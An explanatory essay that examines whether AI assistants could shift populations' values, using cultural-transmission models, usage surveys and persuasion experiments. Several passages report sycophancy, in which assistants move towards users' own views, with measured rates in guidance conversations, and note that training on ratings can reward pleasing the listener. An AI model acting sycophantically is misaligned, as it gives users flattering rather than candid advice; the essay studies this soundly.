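# How widely used AI assistants could spread particular values

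## What would it mean for an AI assistant to spread values?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and writing aids, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to write from vast amounts of human writing. People use them mostly for practical work, but some also ask them how to live. Because a few products supply so many of the answers, researchers who study cultural change have begun to ask whether those answers could shift what populations care about.

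Suppose a woman is offered a better job in a city five hours from her parents and asks an AI assistant whether to accept. The assistant gives a sensible answer that covers the salary, her prospects, her father's health and the friends she would leave behind, but it puts the career points first and gives them slightly more space. She probably doesn't notice. If a million people with much the same choice ask the same assistant, and this slant leads two in every hundred to go when they would otherwise have stayed, 20,000 more people move away from their families. Friends and relatives slant their advice too, often much more strongly, but some value ambition and others value staying close, so much of their effect cancels out across a million families. The assistant's effect doesn't cancel out if it slants everyone's advice in the same direction.

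The numbers are invented, and even if they were right, 20,000 changed decisions would not have to include a single changed value.

### Values, attitudes and beliefs

A value is a general goal or standard that a person uses to rank options across many situations, such as advancing in a career or staying close to family. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a job, a candidate or a tax. A factual belief is a view about how things are, which can be true or false.

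Beliefs, attitudes and values don't always change together. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that rents in the distant city are twice what she had assumed. Her belief about rents changes, she likes the job less, and she turns it down, but her values haven't changed. The rent put her off only because she still cares about money as much as before. Her values could also change without changing her attitude to the offer. Over a year of conversations, she might come to rank her career above closeness to her parents but still refuse this job because the firm looks shaky.

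The distinction matters for the evidence because attitudes are much easier to measure than values. A researcher can ask people about a policy before and after a conversation and compare their answers. A change of value would have to show up in other choices as well, such as how much overtime the woman works or what she later tells her own children to do. If a chatbot changes people's minds about a policy in an experiment, it may have done so entirely by giving them facts. The 20,000 movers may also have simply learned something about salaries.

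A vector here is a carrier that passes a value from one source to many people. Epidemiologists use the word for carriers of disease, such as the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. Calling an assistant a vector leaves open whether it has any values of its own, since an object without values, such as a hymn book, can still spread them. The source of the values an assistant spreads could be the people whose writing it learned from, or the company that shaped its behaviour afterwards.

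### Two accounts of what an assistant does to culture

Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs, values and practices between people through learning rather than genes. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the mathematical biologist Marcus Feldman began to model it in the 1970s with tools from population genetics. A child gets genes from two parents but can pick up a belief from a parent, a schoolfriend or a preacher with ten thousand listeners, and the route affects how fast a population changes and how varied it stays. In the 1980s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson worked out what happens when people copy selectively, for instance by favouring the majority or people whom others respect. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes the field that grew from this work as the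 study of how the distribution of cultural variants changes over time. A variant is one of several competing ways of doing or seeing something.

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this framework to AI. It treats culture as evolving in a roughly Darwinian way, which requires variation (different ideas and practices exist), transmission (people learn them from one another) and selection (people take up some more than others). Earlier technologies changed one or another of these, as the printing press changed transmission. The paper argues that intelligent machines change all three together.

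Their clearest case of variation comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that hardly any human would have played. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the most famous one. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose abruptly after that match, partly because players copied AlphaGo and partly because some found moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had used.

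So people can quickly adopt something a machine produced. But moves in Go are easier to test than values. A player who borrows a move learns within hours whether it wins, while nobody can learn that way whether a career deserves more weight than a family. If people adopt values from assistants, it must be for some reason other than visible success, perhaps trust or repetition. Without such a test, poor values also wouldn't get weeded out the way poor openings do.

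Brinkmann and colleagues propose that chatbots transmit culture by serving as cultural models, meaning sources that people learn from. A chatbot stores what people have written, as a library does, and can also explain it and answer questions about it, as a teacher does. It can pass on biases in that material too. Many language models, for instance, have made assumptions about whether a nurse or a doctor is a man or a woman. Brinkmann and colleagues add that the effect of a bias tends to strengthen as people pass something on repeatedly. This is one reason to take even a slight bias seriously, but it applies only when people pass on what a chatbot tells them, not when someone just uses an answer to make a decision.

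Selection runs in both directions between people and machines. Recommendation systems pick what people see and therefore what they can learn. People influence what machines do by choosing between products and by rating draft answers, which developers use to train a model towards the answers people liked. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that training on these ratings can reward pleasing the listener. Their paper offers a framework and a research agenda, and they call their list of likely effects tentative. It gives reasons to look for an influence on values but doesn't estimate its size.

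Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a way of reaching information other people have accumulated, like print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see it as a mind that people talk to. A market price condenses a huge amount of knowledge about who wants what into one number, losing most of the detail. A language model does something similar to a huge body of text. In their example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's outputs. By the same reasoning, the woman with the job offer is consulting a compressed version of what many strangers have written about leaving home.

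If the assistant is like a price rather than a teacher, one would look for the source of a tilt by asking whose writing and ratings went into it and what got lost, rather than what the assistant itself favours. Farrell and colleagues expect the losses to follow a pattern, since models do best on what is common in their data and worst on what is rare. That could make culture more uniform, a worry they trace back to Max Weber's concerns about bureaucracy. But they also think people could build systems to draw out the variety in the data, for example by having models with different perspectives debate one another. They leave open whether large models will homogenise culture or fragment it.

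Their claim that large models are not agents, and that scaling them up will not make them so, is harder to defend now than in March 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presents agents that take on ongoing responsibilities for their users. But whether AI is an agent matters little to the question of values, because books and markets have changed what people care about without being agents. The two accounts can also be combined. Guilbeault and colleagues, who include James Evans from the Farrell paper, treat AI both as a cultural and social technology and as a new actor that is changing the culture it was built to read.

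### How many people ask, and what they ask about

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people alive. A month later, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives that as a monthly figure. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once, and they can't be added, because many people use both.

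At any given moment, few of these people are asking how to live. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, measures how often people ask Claude such questions. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 by keeping unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Anthropic's own examples include whether to take a job and whether to move far away, so the woman's question is an ordinary one.

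Careers, then, account for about 1.5% of conversations. If each of OpenAI's weekly users had just one conversation a week and the same share held, they would have about 18 million conversations a week about careers. This is only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. Anthropic cautions that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population, and ChatGPT's users may ask about different things.

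Openly moral questions look rarer. Ethics is one of Anthropic's nine categories but falls outside the top four, so it can make up at most 11% of the guidance conversations, which is well under 1% of all conversations. The study doesn't measure political advice, because politics has no category and the classifier left out general requests for opinions, which would include most political questions. The small share for ethics is not very reassuring, because a question like the woman's, about how to weigh ambition against family, would count as a career question.

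None of these figures measures influence. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The real figure could be much higher, since people may not tell a chatbot where else they sought help.

### The argument as a chain

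The case for assistants as powerful carriers of values has six links:

1. People consult assistants on matters where values count.
2. They treat the answers as worth copying.
3. The assistants lean the same way.
4. Users move in that direction.
5. Users become more alike.
6. The change persists.

Any of these links can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so moderate doubts add up. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance. Weaker conclusions need fewer links. The first four are enough for a common shift, in which all users move in the same direction, and that alone could matter a great deal.

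The usage figures support the first link, though they are stronger evidence of general use than of use for decisions about how to live. The second link is less obvious than it looks, because people can use a source of information, such as a railway timetable, without modelling themselves on it. The woman may want only a list of rents. But an assistant may influence people even if they don't defer to it much. If it puts the career points first, she may spend longer thinking about them, whatever she thinks of the assistant.

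The third link can break in two ways. Different assistants may lean in different directions, so that a population using several of them gets more mixed advice. Or one assistant may lean differently for different users. This can happen through sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with the user or move towards the user's view. A sycophantic assistant would tell ambitious users to go and homesick users to stay. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, a subject closely tied to values. Most conversations were still free of it. Anthropic also reports that the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in the previous version. This is good for users who need to hear something unwelcome, but an assistant that bends less to each user may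 also apply whatever lean it has more evenly to all of them.

Experiments can test whether advice shifts users' views, and one has used a job dilemma much like the woman's. Even a clear result would not show whether users become more alike. Suppose three people weigh career against family at 3, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If advice adds one point to each, they end at 4, 6 and 8, as far apart as before. If it draws each of them halfway towards 6, they end at 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, and the gap between the outer two halves. Only the second is convergence, a fall in the spread of views. A study that reports only the average would show a rise in both cases.

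Persistence is the hardest link to test, because assistants have been in wide use for only a few years. A shift in values might fade within weeks of a conversation, or last only as long as the advice continues. It might also reinforce itself. Brinkmann and colleagues think it inevitable that future models will learn from a mixture of human and machine writing, so a leaning in one generation of models could influence what people write and, through that text, the next generation of models. At the extreme, this could lead to lock-in, where a set of values stays dominant even after its original cause has gone. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that people often conform to those immediately around them, which can counteract this by keeping groups different from one another.

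## What do models of cultural transmission predict?

AI assistants advise people who already copy one another. A woman with a job offer, for example, may know what most of her friends did at her age and have an older colleague whose life she would like to have. Boyd, Richerson and others built models that represent such influences as simple rules, and used them to work out what happens to a population whose members follow those rules.

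Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, gives the example of a couple who want a quiet dinner but queue for the busiest restaurant because they assume the crowd knows something. Jansson simulated guests arriving one at a time and choosing among five restaurants without knowing anything about the food. When guests chose a restaurant roughly in proportion to the number of people already there, some restaurants did better than others, but the lead kept changing. When guests favoured busy restaurants more than proportionally, one restaurant came to dominate.

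Only the second version has conformist bias. If 70% of a group does something, a person who copies a random member has a 70% chance of doing it too. A conformist's chance has to be higher than 70%, by the definition in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*.

### Copying the majority

*Model 5*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, sets out the few assumptions behind Boyd and Richerson's 1985 model. Suppose everyone ranks either career or family first, and let p be the share who rank career first. In each round, new learners replace the whole population. Each learner looks at three people picked at random, because three is the smallest sample that can contain both a majority and a minority. The strength of conformity is D, which runs from 0 to 1.

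If two of the three rank career first, the learner does so with probability 2/3 + D/3. At D = 0 this amounts to copying one of the three at random, and at D = 1 the learner always follows the majority. If only one of the three ranks career first, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. Learners always follow a unanimous sample. With p = 0.6 and D = 0.4, the numbers are:

| How many of the three rank career first | Chance of such a sample | Chance that the learner ranks career first | Product |
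|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ = 0.216 | 1 | 0.2160 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) = 0.432 | 2/3 + D/3 = 0.8 | 0.3456 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² = 0.288 | 1/3 − D/3 = 0.2 | 0.0576 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ = 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.619, so career gains about two percentage points. In the general case the terms without D add up to p, and the terms with D simplify to give

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p′ is the share in the next round. The factor 2p − 1 is career's lead over family, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is negative if career is behind, and then p falls. The factor p(1 − p) slows the change when nearly everyone agrees, because few samples are then mixed.

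The first round adds only about two points, but the early gains increase as the lead grows. The share rises from 60% to 61.9%, 64.2% and 66.8% over the first three rounds, and reaches 73% after five, 91% after ten and about 99% after fifteen. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 9% after ten rounds. An exact 50:50 split does not change, but any small lead grows by a factor of about 1 + D/2 per round, an increase of 20% here. Much weaker conformity eventually produces the same result. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a slightly different formula, in which a setting of 1 means random copying, and finds that even a setting of 1.1 spreads the more common variant to the whole population.

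If nobody has a variant (p = 0), nobody will have it in the next generation either (p′ = 0). Conformity increases the share of whichever variant is already more common, but it can't introduce a new one. In *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) extended the model to more than two variants, again with learners who never adopt something that nobody in their sample has. They also proved that the variant with the largest initial share takes over even if it lacks a majority. For example, if three variants start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the one at 40% takes over.

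For the same reason, conformity makes it very hard for new ideas to spread. In *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) calculated how often one person's innovation eventually spreads to everyone in a group of 25. The chance is 4% if people copy at random, but about one in ten million if they are conformists who sample three people, although the paper's version of conformity is more extreme than Boyd and Richerson's. A conforming population would therefore resist an assistant's lean towards an unusual value, but would amplify the lean if that value became the more common one.

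Conformity makes people within a group more alike but can keep groups different. *Model 5* simulated 1,000 people who started out split about evenly between two variants, with the strength of conformity, D, set to 1. Everyone ended up with the same variant, but which variant that was differed between runs. Averaged over all the runs, the share of people holding each variant stayed near 50%, as it did when nobody conformed.

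The speed of these changes depends on how much time a round represents. The model replaces everyone in each round, which suits generations better than months. If only one adult in ten reconsiders a value in a given round, the effective D falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and the same change takes roughly ten times as many rounds.

### Copying a single source

To explain prestige, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that learners copy people to whom others defer, because it is often hard to see who is good at something. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, separate cues about the person, such as a job title, generosity or a confident manner, from cues about how others treat the person, such as how many already copy them. The second kind can snowball, much as conformity does, because each new follower makes the person look more worth following.

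Nakata and colleagues found no agreed formula for prestige bias. In their simulations, 10% of people have ten times as much prestige as everyone else. If learners choose whom to copy in proportion to prestige, they copy someone from that 10% about 53% of the time.

One-to-many transmission takes this to the limit, with a single source that everybody consults. Whether assistants really have prestige is a separate matter, since the arithmetic needs only a source that moves people. Let x be the weight a person gives to career over family, on a scale from 0 to 10, let A be the position of the source on that scale, and let m be the fraction of the distance to A that the person moves in each round. Then

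x′ = (1 − m)x + mA

Subtracting A from both sides gives x′ − A = (1 − m)(x − A), so the gap between the person and the source is multiplied by 1 − m each round. Subtracting one person's equation from another's cancels A, so the gap between two people is also multiplied by 1 − m. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is multiplied by (1 − m)².

With m = 0.05, the gap to the source halves in about 14 rounds, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. The three people at 3, 5 and 7 in the earlier example would by then have moved about halfway towards 6. The variance would be a little under a quarter of what it was.

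This is not a forecast, because m is unknown and could be tiny. If people moved 5% of the way every week, half the gap would close in a little over three months. At 0.1% a week, it would take about 13 years. In the model, m is also the same for everyone, and there are no influences in the opposite direction.

A single source can introduce a ranking that nobody holds, whereas conformity would leave that ranking at 0%. In the either-or version, suppose 5% of people adopt the source's ranking in each round, whatever they held before. A new ranking then rises from 0% to 5% after one round and 51% after 14.

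*Light Will be Thrown* (2016) reports that, in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's models, a new variant spreads faster when one person passes it on to many others than when each person passes it on to only one or a few. Aoki and colleagues found, however, that having a single teacher greatly affects whose innovations spread to everyone, but doesn't change how many do unless the teacher also innovates more than other people. In their model, every newcomer copies the teacher, and when the teacher dies, another member of the group becomes the teacher. In a group of 25, the teacher's innovations eventually spread to everyone 52% of the time and any other person's 2% of the time, compared with 4% for everybody under random copying. If each person produces one innovation per generation, the expected number that spread to everyone is 0.52 from the teacher plus 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 from everyone else, or 1.00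 in total, the same as without a teacher.

Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, dropped the assumption that all variants are equally good at surviving. For innovations that tended to be better than what they replaced, meaning that people who had them lived longer or were less likely to give them up, the chance of taking over was 22.5% without a teacher and only 5.7% with one. For innovations that tended to be worse, a teacher raised the chance slightly, from 2.4% to 2.9%. When people copy whatever variant the teacher has, its quality has less effect on whether it spreads. This is worrying if selection among values is already weak, as it may be when nobody can see whether a value has worked. But the teachers in this model are drawn from the learners and keep one variant for life, while a company can retrain or replace an AI assistant at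 any time.

### When a shift and a convergence come apart

The pull towards A moves the average and shrinks the differences between people at once. Small changes to the model separate the two effects.

Suppose first that the assistant pushes everyone's position by the same amount c, so that x′ = x + c. The mean rises by c, but the variance doesn't change, because c cancels when one person's position is subtracted from another's. An assistant might have this effect if it reminded every user of the same career points and each user then gave career a little more weight. Researchers can tell a push from a pull by looking at people who start beyond the source's position. A pull towards 6 lowers someone who is at 7, while a push raises them further. A limited scale can make the two harder to tell apart. If nobody can answer above 10, a long enough push will pile people up at the top, and the measured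 spread will fall even though nothing has pulled their views together.

A population can also converge without any central source. In *Model 8*, from the same tutorial, each person adopts the average position of n others picked at random. The mean stays the same, and the variance falls to 1/n of its previous value every round, so with n = 5 almost all disagreement disappears within a few rounds. People becoming more alike is therefore not by itself evidence that an assistant is responsible.

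Real populations don't collapse like this, partly because people keep producing new differences. They misremember, have odd experiences and think for themselves. If these add an amount E to the variance each round, the pull model gives

V′ = (1 − m)²V + E

where V is the variance now and V′ the variance in the next round. The variance stops changing when V = E / (1 − (1 − m)²), which is about 10E for m = 0.05 and is never zero as long as E isn't. *Models for cultural inheritance I. Group mean and within group variation* (1973) reached a similar result for people whom their own group pulls towards its average. However weak that pull, which the paper calls g, the variation within the group settles at a finite level.

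The two pulls can act together. Suppose people already move 20% of the way towards their group's average in each round, so that g = 0.2. Without an assistant, the variance settles at E / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8E. Adding an assistant with m = 0.05 lowers this by 18%, to E / (1 − 0.75²), or about 2.3E. But the mean still moves all the way to the assistant's position, covering half the distance in the same 14 rounds as before. The group's pull doesn't slow this shift, because the group's average moves too. On these assumptions, a weak but persistent lean mainly moves everyone in the same direction, and a study that looked only for shrinking differences would miss most of the effect.

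A population can become more divided when people use different assistants. If half of all users consult an assistant at 3 and the other half consult one at 8, each half converges on its own assistant's position, forming two clusters. The population's variance would then approach 6.25, compared with 2.7 for people at 3, 5 and 7. Someone who used both assistants equally would drift towards 5.5. People who use no assistant remain a separate group, which can also widen the total spread.

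Sycophancy makes the source's position depend on the user. If a fraction s of the position an assistant expresses is the user's own, the effective pull drops from m to m(1 − s). With s = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the gap takes about 27 rounds to halve instead of 14. An assistant that gave users a stronger version of their own views could drive them apart. *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (Michaud and Jansson, 2026) models this for two groups on opposite sides of an issue. A share τ of each message comes from the receiver's own position, and the channel strengthens the whole message by a factor β. If the groups are equally far from the middle, whatever they hear in common cancels out, and each hears roughly βτ times its own view. A small gap between them then grows if βτ is greater than 1, as with τ = 0.8 and β = 1.5. Whether the groups stay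 apart depends on where they started, because the same amplification can also move both in the same direction.

### How strongly people copy in experiments

A model can show that a rule would produce a pattern without showing that people follow the rule. Jansson points out that conformity is enough to explain a crowded restaurant, but good food might be too. The models apply to assistants only if people copy in roughly the way the models assume.

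Conformist bias exists, but it isn't overwhelming. Nakata and colleagues report laboratory experiments in which people conform under the conditions where theory predicts it is beneficial, such as when learning for oneself takes little effort and the environment keeps changing. They also report that people who can see both which options are popular and which have succeeded often prefer to follow the successful ones. Denton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of several lines was longest, and conformity grew stronger as the number of lines rose from two to six. Since most questions about how to live have more than two answers, tests with two options may understate conformity.

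Other work finds little conformity in the strict sense of copying the majority disproportionately. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, people saw cards that others had filled with either writing or drawings and then made their own. They copied in proportion to what was on display or less, but slightly preferred writing. The paper predicts that a display consisting entirely of drawings would end up about 80% writing if later participants kept replenishing it. A small preference that everyone shares can therefore greatly change what a group does without any conformist bias, so such a preference is a closer parallel to a slanted assistant than the majority model is.

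*Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014) fitted models to 64 datasets from experiments in which people worked out ways of communicating. Of these, 30% showed significant evidence of conformity, 37% showed significant evidence of a preference for particular content, and some showed both. People mostly stuck with what they had used before unless they met something better. The basic models above all leave out this attachment to one's own habits, which is presumably stronger for values than for drawings or signs.

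People can also go along with a majority without adopting its way of doing things. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults used an inefficient technique when most of the people they had watched used it. They chose the efficient technique when the demonstrators were evenly split, and they showed no sign of copying the inefficient one outside the experimental setting.

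Conformity is even harder to detect outside the laboratory. Researchers often plot the chance that someone adopts a variant against its share of the population. Random copying gives a straight line, and conformity gives an S-shaped curve that lies below the line when the variant is rare and above it when it is common. But Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, produced the same curve in simulations in which nobody conformed. Denton and colleagues recount that other researchers reran the simulations with possibly more realistic assumptions. The curve then disappeared when people merely preferred one variant, and was only faint when they copied from a favoured subset of the population. Acerbi (2017), in *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)*, replied that the original paper had not denied that the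 curve could be evidence of conformity, but had argued that other explanations needed attention. Millions of people who follow one assistant are also copying from a favoured subset, in this case a single source, so they might look a little like conformists in population data.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes one of the cleaner tests of prestige. Participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and could answer for themselves or copy someone else in their group. Prestige was the number of times others had copied a person, so the experimenters didn't have to invent reputations. According to Nakata and colleagues, participants used this count to decide whom to copy when the earlier copying had been based on people's scores.

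So people follow reputation, at least when it tracks who gets the answers right. But quiz questions have right answers, and none of these experiments measured how far people moved on a question of values that has none, such as whether to put career or family first. Without a visible score, people could rely on reputation and majorities more than they did in the laboratory, or they could just as well fall back on what they already believe.

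### Copying ideas or rebuilding them

Cultural attraction theory, which grew out of the work of the anthropologist Dan Sperber, questions whether copying accurately describes how ideas spread. It holds that people rebuild an idea from what they hear, using what they already know and care about, and tend to change it in predictable directions, towards points called attractors. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that the job would give her more room to grow. If she has always worried about money, she may later remember the advice as "take it, it pays better", and repeat that version to her sister.

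The pull model can include this. Let B be the position towards which a person's own temperament and circumstances draw them, and b the fraction of the distance to B that they move each round:

x′ = (1 − m − b)x + mA + bB

The person stops moving at x = (mA + bB) / (m + b). If m = 0.05, b = 0.2, the assistant's position A is 8 and the person's anchor B is 3, the person stops at 4. That is a fifth of the way from the anchor to the assistant's position, and the person moves no further however many years the conversations continue. If the conversations end, the person drifts back to 3. If people's anchors differ, their final positions differ by 80% as much.

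This prediction is very different from that of the group model, in which the same m eventually moved the average all the way to A. Both models have a second force four times as strong as the assistant, but the assistant can gradually move a group's average, whereas a personal anchor stays fixed, at least in this model. The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on whether a person's values rest mainly on what other people currently think or on something stable, such as temperament or the demands of having children. If they rest mainly on what other people think, even a slight lean could eventually have a very large effect.

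Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied to the argument from rebuilding with their own models. In one, individuals copy very inaccurately, but the population still preserves its ideas accurately. This can happen because errors cancel out. If a learner understands each of three people correctly 80% of the time and goes with the majority, the learner ends up with the right version about 90% of the time. This works when mistakes are random, but if everyone who hears "room to grow" remembers "more money", the majority will be wrong too.

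This objection is weaker for an assistant than for a rumour, because users get the assistant's advice directly. A rumour passes through many people, each of whom can bend it a little further towards an attractor. Each user of an assistant can still rebuild its advice, but the distortions don't build up from one user to the next unless people pass the advice on. Some of the assistant's leanings may also point towards an attractor already, in which case the way people rebuild what they hear would help those leanings spread.

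## Do people copy an assistant as an expert or as a majority?

If users treat an assistant's answers as the word of an expert, it can spread a ranking of values that hardly anyone holds. If they instead take its answers as a sign of what most people think, they should drift back toward their earlier values once they find out that most people disagree. Researchers described both tendencies by studying how people learn from other people, so they may not apply to how people learn from an assistant.

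### The cues that give a source prestige

People judge prestige by cues such as visible skill, success and attention from others. An assistant shows skill whenever it fixes a spreadsheet or explains a lease in seconds, and the user can often check that the answer works. It is less clear whether this skill makes users take its views on how to live seriously, but among people a reputation in one subject often carries over to others, as when footballers advertise watches. Some users also seek personal advice. In February 2026, 20% of US adults used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

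The woman with the job offer can see what twenty years of putting work first have brought her older colleague. She may copy all of the colleague's habits because she can't tell which ones mattered. ChatGPT has no career and no ageing parents, so it has no comparable success in life for her to imitate.

An assistant with more than a billion weekly users gets attention, but people mostly use it alone, so they rarely see anyone else defer to it. Its wide use for emails and homework is also poor evidence that people would take its advice about a marriage.

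Two experiments tested whether people take up strategies from a machine that does well at a task. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people looked for the most profitable route through small networks in which each move won or lost points. They played in chains of eight, and each player watched the previous player's route before entering their own. People tend to avoid routes with a large early loss, even if bigger gains lie beyond it. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite tendency. This helped the next person score higher, but the gain soon disappeared later in the chain because people copied less faithfully when a route went against their dislike of losses. This resembles the rebuilding that cultural attraction theory describes.

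Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) found a more lasting effect in a similar task, reported in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. Their 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines, which had learned that accepting early losses opened up the largest rewards. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine. The strategy survived in every later generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations. In the other six, it spread to people at first and then died out. In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

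The two experiments differed in several ways. In 2022 each player saw only one predecessor, and the algorithm was no better than people overall. In 2025 the machines were clearly better, and learners could compare scores before choosing whom to copy. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, the machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random, which suggests that this choice was important.

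The experimenters never told people which players were machines, so people were copying success rather than relying on AI's reputation. People choosing between career and family have no score to show them whom to copy. If an assistant's lean went against people's existing inclinations, it might fade as they passed it on, as happened in the 2022 experiment, although the assistant could also repeat it to each new person.

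### Hearing a majority in one answer

Many users know that an assistant learned from a vast amount of human writing, and it often uses phrases such as "many people find". They might therefore take its answer as a summary of what most people think or, on a technical subject, what most specialists think. Public and specialist opinion can differ widely. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic questions and found that 93% held at least one view that goes against the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

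Either inference can be wrong. People who write a lot are not a representative sample, and developers keep training a model after it has learned from their writing. A single answer also hides how divided people are. Suppose 60% of the relevant writers put career first. If the woman asked one of them at random, she would have a 60% chance of hearing that career matters more. An assistant that always gave the most common answer would tell everyone that career matters more. If everyone then adopted its answer, the share putting career first would rise from 60% to 100% in one round, compared with 65% for the strictest conformists in the three-person model. This would happen even if no user had a conformist bias, because the assistant's answer is already the majority view.

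An assistant can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If three friends all ask ChatGPT and then tell the woman to take the job, she may count three opinions when she has heard something closer to one.

Researchers could test directly whether people take an assistant's answer as the majority view. They could ask users what share of the public they think agrees with the answer, and then tell half of them the true figure. Users who adopted the answer because they thought most people agreed with it should move back toward their earlier view when they learn that most people don't. None of the experiments below included this step, so the idea that people copy an assistant as a majority is plausible but largely untested.

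### Trust and political use

The public as a whole doesn't treat assistants as authorities, at least on the news. The Reuters Institute's international survey *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. But trust in news from chatbots was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to try them. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though Press Gazette (2026) reports no rise in the UK or the US, and only 1% of people call AI their main source.

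Political use is also limited. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. Only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. But among people who used chatbots at all, 32% had used them to research current affairs or political issues before the election, which the paper estimates is equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Of those who had sought political information this way, 87% found the chatbots accurate and 62% found them politically neutral.

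Newer US figures don't show a clear surge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Before the 2026 midterms, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults in an October Pew survey said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI.

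*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports that 40% of those who used chatbots for the elections, or about 3% of all adults, sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, while 71% used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who get news from chatbots ask them how reliable a source is. Using a chatbot to check claims and sources is closer to consulting an expert than to finding out what the crowd thinks.

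### Changing what people believe about the source

If users defer to an assistant as an expert, damage to its reputation should weaken its influence. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss one of the six economic questions with ChatGPT. All of them held a view on their question that economists reject, and ChatGPT was told to talk them out of it without making anything up. Before the conversation, some people read one of three messages. The mildest was a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The second claimed that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the political side the reader opposed. The strongest repeated that claim and described donations and public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photograph of him beside a politician from the party the reader opposed.

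Without any message, agreement with the original view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the strongest message. The strongest message cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval 16 to 40). The share of people who gave up their original view altogether dropped from 34% to 22%.

So reputation matters, but almost three-quarters of the effect remained after people read a message directly attacking ChatGPT's reputation. Those who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they were still engaging with ChatGPT's arguments and not simply dismissing the source.

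The message about training data might have worked by making people doubt that ChatGPT's answers reflected a majority view, because a skewed collection of writing is a poor guide to what most people think. But the general warning also gave people a reason to doubt that the answers were representative, and it had no detectable effect. Whether people thought ChatGPT was slanted towards the other party seems to have mattered more.

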